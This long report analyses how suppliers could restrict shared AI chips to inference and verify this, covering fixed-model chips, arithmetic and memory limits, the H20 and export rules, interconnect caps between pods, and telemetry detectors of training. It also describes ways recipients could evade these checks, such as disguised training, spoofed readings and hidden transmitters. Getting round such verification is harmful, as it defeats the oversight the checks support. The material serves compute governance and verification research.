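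Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* points out that the two-layer method doesn't help owners of existing cards, because Taalas can make the change only before a chip leaves the factory. One analyst in the article advises buyers to treat the chip and the model as a single, shorter-lived asset. Another thinks the chips are best suited to steady, high-volume work such as customer service and fraud detection. The Next Platform is more optimistic and argues that major releases are becoming less frequent and that people grow attached to the models they use.

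A tax office could probably accept a year-old model that sorts its letters reliably. A rival power that wanted AI for cybersecurity or scientific research would have much more reason to refuse one. Both would depend on the supplier for the next generation, but they would keep the model already in their chips if the supplier withdrew from the deal.

If the model is secret, the supplier also risks exposing its weights. Laboratories can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph its wiring, and in a fixed chip the wiring contains the weights. A recipient that recovered them could fine-tune the model on other machines. Suppliers would be safer using models whose weights are already public, but that again means offering something less than their best.

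### Checking that a chip is as limited as claimed

A supplier that designed the chips already knows what they can do, and mainly needs to make sure the recipient doesn't alter them. In a treaty between rivals that both make chips, each side must also check designs it had no part in. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a hypothetical agreement of this kind. States would declare their advanced AI chips, give each one a unique identifier and keep certain design features in all of them. Inspectors would try to establish that few of the declared chips lacked those features.

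Inspectors can work from samples if they only need to show that not many chips have forbidden circuits. If 5 percent of 32,000 chips had them, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only 1 percent did, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for the same chance. Losing that many chips would be acceptable, so inspectors could use the surest way to see inside a chip, which is to grind it down and image each layer. They would then check that the images match the approved design.

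A fixed-model chip is the easiest kind to examine. Inspectors could give it thousands of prompts and compare its outputs with those of the declared model, though this would not reveal extra circuits that the prompts never used. They would also measure how much of the chip is writable memory and how much of its arithmetic can use numbers from that memory. Attention and adapters both need some of this arithmetic, but if the amount were small enough, no software the recipient wrote could make training practical. Because Taalas's chips for different models share all but two layers, inspectors could study the shared layers thoroughly once and then concentrate on the two that change.

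For a transformer-only chip, the verifier has to show that no program, however clever, can train a model on it. The verifier could pay a team of engineers to spend several months trying to write one. If they succeeded, the verifier would know that the chip can train models, but if they failed, a larger team might still succeed. This test would hardly be worth running on a chip that is merely tuned for inference.

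Inspectors also need to know whether anyone has changed a chip since they approved it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should be "tamper-evident", meaning that interference leaves signs inspectors can find, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. He considers this more realistic than making chips that nobody can alter. The standard suits fixed chips particularly well, since changing a model stored in ROM would mean rebuilding the chip.

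Ansari cites estimates that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. He also warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would leave suppliers with less power to insist on special designs. Restricted chips might follow a similar schedule, and recipients would still have the general-purpose chips they already own.

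## Would limits on arithmetic or memory stop training but not inference?

A supplier without fixed-model chips could sell general-purpose chips weakened in a way that hampers training. It could limit their arithmetic, meaning how many operations they do per second, or the size or speed of their memory. Limiting arithmetic is the better option, because decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Nvidia built such a chip, the H20, in response to American export rules. On paper, it trains models about seven times more slowly than the H100 and generates text slightly faster.

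### Two limits on a chip's speed

Engineers use the "roofline" model to work out which part of a chip is holding a program back. They start with the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it fetches from memory. The chip can't exceed its peak arithmetic rate, and it can't do more work than its memory supplies data for. The lower of the two limits sets the speed:

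speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can fetch from memory per second. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second. It must therefore do about 295 operations per byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Decode does far fewer operations per byte read from memory than an H100 needs to reach its peak speed. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each user's next token requires two operations with it. If the chip serves 32 users at once, it does 64 operations for every two bytes, or 32 per byte. At that ratio, an H100 can reach at most 107 trillion operations per second, 11 percent of its peak. In training and prefill, the chip can use each weight it fetches on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is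 the limit.

A supplier could therefore remove about eight-ninths of an H100's arithmetic capacity without slowing decode for 32 users, while training would take about nine times as long. Any further cut would slow decode and training equally. Serving 128 users with each fetch would use more of that capacity, so the supplier could slow training by a factor of only 2.3 without affecting decode.

Chips' arithmetic performance has grown faster than their memory size and bandwidth. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that 16-bit arithmetic performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, the number of operations a chip can do per byte doubles about every two and a half years. A supplier could therefore remove more arithmetic from newer chips without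 slowing decode, unless operators find ways to use it.

### Why a memory cap does little

Training needs much more memory than inference. The table shows a typical memory budget for a 70-billion-parameter model trained in "mixed precision" with Adam, a common optimizer. Mixed precision means doing most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but storing some values in 32 bits.

| Use of memory | Bytes per parameter | Total for 70 billion parameters |
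|---|---|---|
| Training: 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| Training: 16-bit gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| Training: precise 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Training: Adam's two running averages | 8 | 560 GB |
| **Training total, before intermediate results** | **16** | **1,120 GB** |
| Inference: weights in 8 or 16 bits | 1–2 | 70–140 GB |
| Inference: attention cache for 32 users | – | 84 GB |

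The attention cache stores the model's calculations for earlier tokens. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, it takes about a third of a megabyte per token, and the table is based on a conversation of 8,000 tokens for each user. Inference then needs between 154 and 224 gigabytes in total, and training needs five to seven times as much. With H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, inference needs two or three chips and training needs at least 14.

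This difference is less useful to a supplier than it looks, because training software can split the 1,120 gigabytes among as many chips as the operator has. Each chip stores a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer state, and fetches the other weights it needs from other chips as it works through the layers. With a thousand chips, each slice is about 1.1 gigabytes, though each chip also needs room for the layer it is working on and its intermediate results.

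Suppose the supplier capped every chip's memory at 24 gigabytes. Training would need at least 47 chips, and inference would need seven to ten. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example of a national AI service would still have 768,000 gigabytes in total, almost 700 times what the training run needs. The cap would do little alone, but combining it with slower links between chips might help, because the cap would force the chips to exchange more data.

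The supplier can't simply make the cap much tighter, because large models need a lot of memory even for inference. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, not counting the attention cache. The same memory could hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state needed to train a 42-billion-parameter model.

Limiting memory bandwidth would be worse still. If the supplier halved an H100's bandwidth, decode for 32 users would run at half speed, while training could continue at almost full speed. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) describes mainstream GPUs as having enormous arithmetic throughput but too little memory to hold a modern model. A supplier of chips for inference would want more memory relative to arithmetic throughput.

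### How export rules produced the H20

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, rates chips by "total processing performance", the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800. Under rules issued in October 2023, chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a license for sale to China, as did many scoring between 2,400 and 4,800. The rules also used performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, but set no limit on memory bandwidth.

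Nvidia designed the H20 to score just under 2,400 and gave it faster memory than the H100.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 990 | 148 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Memory size (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Operations per byte needed to keep arithmetic busy | 295 | 37 |
| Roofline limit in training and prefill (trillion operations per second) | 990 | 148 |
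| Roofline limit in decode for 32 users (trillion operations per second) | 107 | 128 |

IFP, an American think tank, similarly said the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. That figure seems to reflect decode with a moderate number of users. Above about 44 users per fetch, arithmetic speed limits the H20 and the H100 becomes faster, at least if the attention cache is small. The H100 is always much faster in prefill.

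Other designers could probably do the same under these rules. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for chip designs that run language models well within the export limits. The best designs were 27 percent faster in decode and 4 percent faster in prefill than a restricted baseline chip.

The H20 is close to what a supplier would want for an inference-only agreement, but it did not reliably keep buyers from training. IFP reported in 2025 that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, may have used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model. A separate American rule forbids the use of such chips in Chinese supercomputers, which in practice limited a data center to about 2,700 H20s. IFP calculated that training the model within that limit would have taken at least four months, which is slow, but a government could easily wait that long.

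Buyers can also make up for weak chips by buying more of them. Ansari points out that export controls rely on someone being able to stop restricted buyers from combining many lower-performance chips, but provide no way to do it. In 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had orders for about 1.3 million H20s, which IFP noted was more than six times the number of chips in Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster. An H20 has a bit less than a sixth of an H100's arithmetic, so for training the orders were equivalent to about 195,000 H100s. If Colossus's chips were all similar to the H100, that was roughly as much arithmetic as the whole cluster had.

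### From the H20 to the H200

Analysts drew different lessons from this. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that hardware controls are "leaky proxies" for what Washington wants to limit, and that Chinese firms will keep getting around them with chips below the thresholds. IFP instead urged BIS to block the H20 shipments and add memory bandwidth to the export thresholds, because inference had become important for developing models as well as for using them. If IFP is right, a chip that is excellent at decode but poor at training may still provide much of the capability the supplier wants to withhold.

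Soon after IFP published its recommendations, the US government stopped unlicensed H20 sales, citing its restrictions on supercomputers, but in July 2025 it said it would license them. On January 13, 2026, BIS switched from presuming it would deny licenses for the H200, a much stronger chip, to reviewing applications case by case. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as the H100 and more memory bandwidth than the H100 or the H20, so it doesn't have the H20's weakness at training.

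BIS relied on conditions of sale instead. Tang and Tran report that shipments to China could not exceed half of those to comparable American users, and that sellers had to identify the downstream users and prevent unauthorized remote access. The chips also had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government would collect a 25 percent tariff. These conditions limit how many chips China gets and who uses them, but they don't reserve the chips for inference. Tang and Tran expect the conditions to be hard to audit once the chips are in China.

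Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimate that the policy would allow sales of just under a million H200s, which together would have about five times the arithmetic capacity of the 1.3 million H20s. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent policy change could narrow the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Permission to sell did not guarantee sales. By February 2026, Beijing was reportedly approving imports selectively and in some cases requiring firms to buy Chinese chips as well, in a 70:30 ratio. It had also reportedly warned firms against buying foreign chips unless necessary. Tang and Tran suggest that China may use the H200 as a stopgap while its own production grows. If so, it would have little reason to accept permanent limits on training in exchange for chips.

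### Slowing only some kinds of work

A designer could also slow particular kinds of work without reducing the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data center chip, and cut its resources one at a time. They wanted a way to slow a dangerous AI system while it was running, but their results also show which limits affect prefill and which affect decode.

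| Change to the simulated chip | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cache cut to one-eighth | 80% | 3% |
| Delay in reaching the shared cache raised eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| Bandwidth of each core's local memory cut to one-eighth | 63% | 17% |
| Main memory bandwidth cut to one-eighth | 34% | 51% |

The shared cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that all its cores can use. Prefill uses the same data many times, so with less cache the chip has to keep refetching that data from main memory. Decode keeps little in the cache, so the limit barely affects it. Building the limit would take little extra hardware, only about 5,000 one-bit storage cells.

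Ma and Forzani did not test training. Training would probably slow down about as much as prefill, because both consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, but someone would need to measure this. The recipient's engineers might also recover some of the lost speed by rewriting their training software to depend less on the cache.

An 80 percent loss makes prefill take five times as long, which is a serious slowdown for a service that processes long documents. The chip could switch the full cache back on for prefill, since the mechanism can change settings while a program runs. But it would need a reliable way to distinguish prefill from training.

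### What the limits cost

Prefill largely determines how much inference a supplier gives up by limiting arithmetic. The next table compares the H20 with the H100, assuming that an H100 reads prompt tokens five times as fast as it writes new ones (the ratio in the Llama figures given earlier) and that the H20's prefill is slower in proportion to its arithmetic and its decode faster in proportion to its bandwidth. The last column shows how much longer training would take on enough H20s to match the H100s' inference output.

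| Prompt tokens read per token written | Inference on the same number of H20s | Training time for equal inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (long answers to short questions) | 5% faster | 7.0 times as long |
| 1 | 1.8 times slower | 3.7 times as long |
| 3 | 3.0 times slower | 2.2 times as long |
| 10 (short answers about long documents) | 4.7 times slower | 1.4 times as long |

The limit slows training sevenfold without slowing inference for a service that mostly generates text, but it slows inference almost as much as training for a service that mostly reads text. Even with the sevenfold slowdown, a government willing to wait could still train models.

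In the earlier example, 32,000 H100s could generate a trillion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model or train that model in under six days. If the service only decoded, about 27,000 H20s could replace them, and those chips would need about 45 days to train the model. If the service also processed three trillion prompt tokens a day, it would need about 155,000 H20s, which could train the model in eight days.

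No redesign of the chip removes this problem, because reading prompts takes arithmetic. Reading three trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Any collection of programmable chips that can do that in a day could carry out the example's training run in 15 days, if it trained as efficiently as it read. If the supplier weakens each chip, the recipient will need more of them to read the same prompts.

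The supplier could slow training further by reducing how much text the service has to process. Many prompts repeat the same instructions or documents, and software can save and reuse the calculations for repeated text. If reuse covered nine-tenths of the prompt tokens, the supplier could provide a tenth of the arithmetic for prefill, and chips with only that much would need 150 days for the training run.

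## Would limiting the links between chips stop training?

A supplier could leave every chip at full speed and instead stop large numbers of chips from working together. Suppose it divides the 32,000 H100s in the earlier example into 250 pods of 128 chips. One pod would need almost four years to train the 70-billion-parameter model, while all 250 together could do it in under six days. An interconnect limit caps how fast data can pass between pods, so that each pod can serve its own users but can't usefully share a training run with the others.

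Ordinary training sends roughly 100,000 times as much data between pods as inference does, so a cap on that traffic could block ordinary training while still allowing inference. But newer training methods need far less communication, and a large enough pod can train a model without sending any data to other pods.

### What crosses a pod's boundary

Developers have four main ways to divide a model's work among chips. In data parallelism, described earlier, groups of chips with identical copies of the model pool their gradients. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices, so the chips must combine partial results several times in every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each group a few consecutive layers, and each group passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. Expert parallelism spreads the parts of a mixture-of-experts model over different chips and sends each token's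 activations to the parts that will process them.

Inference on a large model, like training, uses tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. If the pod can hold the whole model, the traffic from all three stays inside it. Only prompts, answers and the gradients of data-parallel training then have to cross the pod's boundary.

A recipient could also spread a pipeline across several pods, which would send activations between them. Activations are smaller than a full set of gradients but much larger than text. In Llama 3.1 405B, one token's activations take about 33 kilobytes, while identifying the token takes 17 bits.

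### From fixed sets to capped pods

The "Fixed Set" that Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined in 2024 would build the limit into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could work. The manufacturer would assemble the pod and authorize its internal connections in advance. The chips would test for unauthorized changes, such as new firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they found any.

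O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can connect to. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and would check the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them. A regulator could raise or lower the cap. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a 2024 summary of Sastry and colleagues' report, calls built-in limits on connections "compute caps".

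A fixed set of chips is harder to expand but awkward to maintain. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) notes that Meta had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure roughly every 16 days, so it would need a secure way to accept replacement parts. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open question.

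Export rules could give manufacturers a reason to build such chips. Under rebuilding.tech's proposal, written for the American rules of early 2025, a firm in a less trusted country could import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year, or 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. Those features might include fixed sets or slowed connections. The proposal would not relax controls on China or Russia, because a determined state might get around the security features.

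Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in a data center's networking equipment, so it could apply to chips already in use. Their example uses pods of 128 H100s. During ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B, each pod sends and receives about 131 gigabytes per second. They estimate that a pod running inference needs at most 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

They then assume that better training methods could send a hundredth as much data a hundredth as often, which would reduce the training traffic to 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). A cap of 1 megabit per second (0.125 MB/s) would still slow that training about a hundredfold and leave enough bandwidth for text.

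The same cap would block a training pipeline split across pods. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, in an example with a model designed to have small activations, only 12.5 tokens per second could pass from one pod to the next. Even if compression increased this a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's. They rate the feasibility of interconnect limits as high and think the limits could be ready in less than two years. The equipment would be easy to install, but a recipient that abandoned the deal could also remove it easily.

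### The 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built and tested a simple version. They first estimated the traffic from training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients come to 1.34 terabytes. Each node, meaning a group of chips that holds a copy of the model, must send and receive that much data in every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is about 134 gigabytes per second in each direction, or roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second.

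The estimate for inference assumes a node of 72 chips, 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token. That gives 72 × 10,000 × 2, or about 1.4 million bytes per second, rounded to 10⁶. By this estimate, training needs about 100,000 times as much communication as inference.

Their much smaller test cluster had two nodes, each with two Nvidia A100s, connected by 100-gigabit Ethernet. Every 15 seconds, software on each node recorded the total data the node had sent and received. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion, and ran other models to generate text, images and video.

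| Work on the test cluster | Traffic between the two nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 to 3 gigabytes per second on average |
| Training with DiLoCo, a low-communication method | None most of the time, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 kilobytes per second on average |
| Image generation | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

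The proposed cap on links between chips is 1 MB/s, and all the inference work stayed under it once the models had loaded. The DiLoCo training run exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still easy to distinguish from inference.

These results show that the basic method works against ordinary training and a simple use of DiLoCo. But a test on four chips can't show how a commercial service would behave, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they barely tested the system's security. They also estimate that a 72-chip node would need 1.4 MB/s, slightly above the cap they propose. Compressing the text would solve this. Scher and Thiergart think a token could take up less than one bit, and at one bit per token, the node would need only 0.09 MB/s.

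### How long one exchange would take

The prototype measured traffic and raised an alarm when there was too much. If the equipment enforced the cap, the nodes could still exchange updates, but slowly. At 1 MB/s, sending a full set of updates for the 671-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take about 15 days (1.34 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second). The table shows how compression changes this time and compares the result with Scher and Thiergart's stricter cap.

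| Form of the updates | Data in each direction | Time at 1 MB/s | Time at 0.125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter | 1,342 GB | 15.5 days | 124 days |
| Four bits per parameter | 336 GB | 3.9 days | 31 days |
| One bit per parameter | 84 GB | 23 hours | 7.8 days |
| 150 times smaller than the two-byte form | 9 GB | 2.5 hours | 20 hours |

An ordinary training run exchanges gradients hundreds of thousands of times, so even 2.5 hours per exchange would make it far too slow. Training becomes more practical if the nodes can do useful work for hours between exchanges. Exchanges are also faster for smaller models, taking about a tenth as long for a 70-billion-parameter model.

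As a rough estimate, the better training methods Scher and Thiergart allow for would reduce the large model's traffic to about 13 MB/s. A cap of 1 MB/s would still make training 13 times slower, so a run that normally takes two months would take a little over two years. Under the stricter cap, it would take about 18 years.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that recipients couldn't get around a limit by training for longer, because a reasonable limit would slow training by a factor of, say, 100. On these assumptions, their own cap would slow it by much less. A supplier that expects the agreement to last several years should prefer the stricter cap and require the recipient to compress its text.

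### How little communication training needs

Researchers developed low-communication training for ordinary engineering reasons. Developers want to train across several data centers when one site can't get enough electricity, and some groups want to pool computers that are connected only over the internet.

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication training", dates from 2023. Each group of chips starts with the same model and trains its own copy on different text for many steps. The groups then average their changes, apply the average to the shared model and begin again. If they take 100 steps between exchanges, they communicate a hundredth as often as they would if they did so after every step. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the average of their changes can be less useful than an update the groups had calculated together.

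Other methods make each exchange smaller. The software can send only the most important changes, round them to a few bits, and save whatever it leaves out for the next exchange. A later version of DiLoCo sends one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training, so they wait less.

These methods first worked on small models. Scher and Thiergart cite a test in which a model with 150 million parameters performed about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. At 1.1 billion parameters, performance was slightly worse with 125 steps and fell further with 500. In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* reported training a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and described this as the largest collaborative decentralized training run so far.

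According to Rahman, that project compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. This result led Rahman to raise the compression factor, one of the main assumptions in Rahman's simulation of distributed training, from 16 to 150. It also exceeds the hundredfold compression that Scher and Thiergart allowed for in 2024, when their best evidence came from fine-tuning. However, the Covenant run was small by frontier standards, with about an eightieth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

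Experts disagree about how long interconnect limits will remain useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the long-term value of fixed sets "increasingly questionable", citing Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart think better methods are unlikely to completely close the gap between gradients and text.

Their own figures suggest that the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference could become narrow. Once they allow for better methods, training needs about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference, down from 1.5 million times. Another hundredfold improvement would nearly eliminate the gap. Compressing text to one bit per token would widen it to about 2,600 times, but a supplier can do that only once, while training methods may keep improving. The parties would therefore need to review the cap regularly,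 and they can't lower it below what inference needs.

Rahman's simulation estimates what slow connections cost a developer. It assumes the developer spreads a training run over many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s, and has about two years to finish. The next table shows the cheapest hardware that would do as much useful training as 10²⁵ FLOP in a single cluster.

| Bandwidth at each site | Cost of hardware |
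|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | $13 million |
| 12.5 MB/s | $31 million |
| 3.75 MB/s | $119 million |
| 1.25 MB/s | $2.8 billion |

The cost rises steeply at the bottom of the table, which suggests that a cap near 1 MB/s could seriously hinder even low-communication training. However, a pod of 128 chips can hold a much larger model than one of Rahman's sites, so the steep rise might begin at a different bandwidth. The simulation also extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model to far more of both.

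Rahman considers bandwidth caps ineffective for hidden sites, because their owners could buy faster internet connections. A supplier that shares compute, however, knows where the pods are and can control the equipment that connects them.

### Training inside one pod

An interconnect limit does not prevent training that stays within a pod. The commercial pods in Rahman's list range from 32 to 8,960 chips. The table shows how long some of them would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and to complete the 70-billion-parameter training run described earlier. It assumes that the chips reach about 40 percent of their peak speed, as the H100s did in that run.

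| Pod | Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 pod in Scher and Thiergart's example | 128 | 226 days | 3.9 years |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 179 days | 3.1 years |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 126 days | 2.2 years |
| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 7 days | 44 days |

With Google's pod, the cap would hardly matter. Even with only 128 H100s per pod, each of the 250 pods could train a separate model past the draft treaty's limit within a year. Reaching the frontier would be much harder. One such pod would need more than 23 years to match the roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train even Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024.

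Scher and Thiergart recommend making pods large enough for efficient inference but not much larger. A pod of 16 H100s could hold DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per parameter, with almost half of its memory left for users' conversations. Training on this pod would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 31 years to complete the example run. But small pods usually serve fewer users per chip, so the supplier would have to provide more chips for the same service. Future models may need bigger pods, and a pod of newer chips can do more training than a pod with the same number of older ones. The agreement should therefore limit a pod's total computing power as well as its number of chips.

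Adapter training is harder to block. An adapter with 0.4 percent as many parameters as the 671-billion-parameter model would take up about 5.4 gigabytes and could cross a 1 MB/s link in an hour and a half, without compression. A recipient could also train it inside a single pod. The cap might stop someone from building a new frontier model while allowing a lot of fine-tuning, so it can't enforce a ban on changing weights.

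Reinforcement learning raises a similar doubt, because most of its computing goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either method and want researchers to investigate whether they could produce large gains in capability under a cap.

### What the cap does to legitimate work

A pod has to load a model before it can serve anyone, and the cap makes loading slow. Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load at 0.125 MB/s, compared with 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, an ordinary data center speed. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours.

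The recipient could also use that window to exchange training updates, so the fast connection should only carry data into the pod. This would still allow the pod to load models, but training also requires it to send updates out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest an additional check, in which the model first goes to a server the verifier trusts, where someone confirms that it is approved. Operators could reduce the need for fast transfers by storing their most-used models inside the pod.

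Images remain a problem because they contain much more data than text. The prototype's traffic reached 700 KB/s while it generated one image every two seconds. If traffic grew in proportion, a pod producing ten images a second would need about 14 MB/s, which is more than efficient low-communication training is estimated to need. Better image compression would help, and Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping most pods for text and supervising the others more closely.

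The cap would also restrict how operators organize text services. Some run prefill on one group of chips and decode on another, which requires moving the attention cache between them. For the 8,000-token conversation in the earlier memory example, the cache is about 2.6 gigabytes and would take 44 minutes to cross a 1 MB/s link. Both groups would so have to be in the same pod, and the supplier would have to allow for that when choosing the pod's size.

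### Making the limit trustworthy

The prototype's readings come from software on machines that the operator controls. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe this version as "trivially spoofable", and it doesn't cover every possible network connection. The prototype may be good enough for a company that wants to reassure its own government, but a recipient that wants to cheat could report false numbers.

A stronger version would put the limit in equipment that the operator can't alter without leaving evidence. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite a separate 2026 prototype by a group called Amodo, which limits traffic with data processing units, network cards that have their own processors. Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras and random inspections, and check the supply of approved cables and switches. They also suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, because a hidden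 transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for distributed training.

Inspectors would have to be thorough. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could be enough to pass averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate. If each chip instead limited its own arithmetic, a cheater would have to defeat the limit on every chip they wanted to use.

The inspections would at least reveal little about the recipient's work. The verifier needs to know only how much data crosses each boundary, so the recipient can encrypt the contents. A health ministry, for example, would probably accept cameras on its network switches more readily than a record of every prompt its doctors sent.

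## Can a monitor tell training from inference by watching the chips?

An interconnect limit can't stop a recipient from training inside a single pod, so a verifier may also want to know what the chips in each pod are doing. It could monitor physical signals, such as power draw and memory use, without reading any prompts or model weights. Several research teams tested this idea in 2026. Their detectors recognized ordinary training very reliably but were much less reliable at recognizing some disguised training. None of the teams tested a large cluster serving real users.

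### The traces that training leaves

Training repeats the same cycle of computing and pooling gradients many thousands of times. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so power draw rises and falls across the whole cluster at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) bases its model of this cycle on published measurements. Each cycle lasts about a second, arithmetic fills 55 to 80 percent of it, and power drops by about 30 percent while the chips communicate.

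A large inference service's power draw also fluctuates, but not at one steady frequency. Requests arrive at different times and vary in length, and the serving software adds and removes users at every decode step.

The cycle is fainter on a single chip, which has no other chips to wait for. But *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the optimizer's update of the weights, which has no equivalent in inference, stands out even there. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip briefly draws less power.

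Training and inference also use memory differently over time. A training program usually fills the memory during its first steps, and then its use levels off. In an inference service, the attention cache grows and shrinks as conversations begin and end. Utilization, the share of time a chip is busy, tends to have a regular pattern in training and to vary with user demand in inference. Chips that train together also exchange data in regular bursts.

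A verifier needs access to the site to see most of this. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that gradient traffic stays on a cluster's internal network, and that a constant load of 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s draw, doesn't even show that a building contains AI chips.

### An experiment with nine readings

The broadest test so far used readings that Nvidia chips already report. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of them once a second: processor and memory utilization, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the chip over its connection to the host computer. Collecting these readings doesn't noticeably slow the chip.

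They made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 in which they tried to disguise the training. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They divided the readings into 30-second windows and gave them to a random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees vote on the answer. They kept all the windows from a run together, so the program was never tested on a run it had partly learned from.

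| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows labeled correctly |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of "training" labels that were right |
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows that the detector caught |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows that it wrongly labeled as training |

The detector also classified undisguised work with at least 99 percent accuracy on GPU models it had not seen before, but it needed training data from a variety of chips. Detectors trained only on data from a consumer chip often did worse than random guessing on data center chips.

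Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented new ways to disguise training, measured how many got past the detector, and retrained it on them. Once the detector had learned from a type of disguise, it caught every example of that type. In a harder test, they left one type out of the detector's training data and checked whether it could still catch that type. On average, it caught 95.2 percent of disguised training of the omitted type, and at least 99.6 percent when the disguised training used several GPUs.

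In the last round, the attackers could examine how the detector worked internally. Some of their attacks evaded the existing version up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on some of these attacks, the detector caught 43 to 87 percent of the types it had not yet seen. Even this result may overstate how well the retrained detector works, because the attackers had studied only the previous version.

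### Small errors on ten thousand chips

With a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, the detector would raise many false alarms in a large data center. If a recipient used 10,000 GPUs, all for inference, they would produce 28.8 million windows a day, or 2,880 per GPU. The detector would wrongly flag about 881,000 of those windows, and at any moment about 306 GPUs would appear to be training.

The 97.4 percent precision wouldn't carry over to this data center either, because more than 60 percent of the runs in the experiment were training. If the recipient secretly trained on 100 of its 10,000 GPUs, the detector would flag about 99 of them, along with about 303 that were running inference, so only about a quarter of the flags would be right.

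The verifier can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags from the same GPU. The table shows how much this would help if errors were independent.

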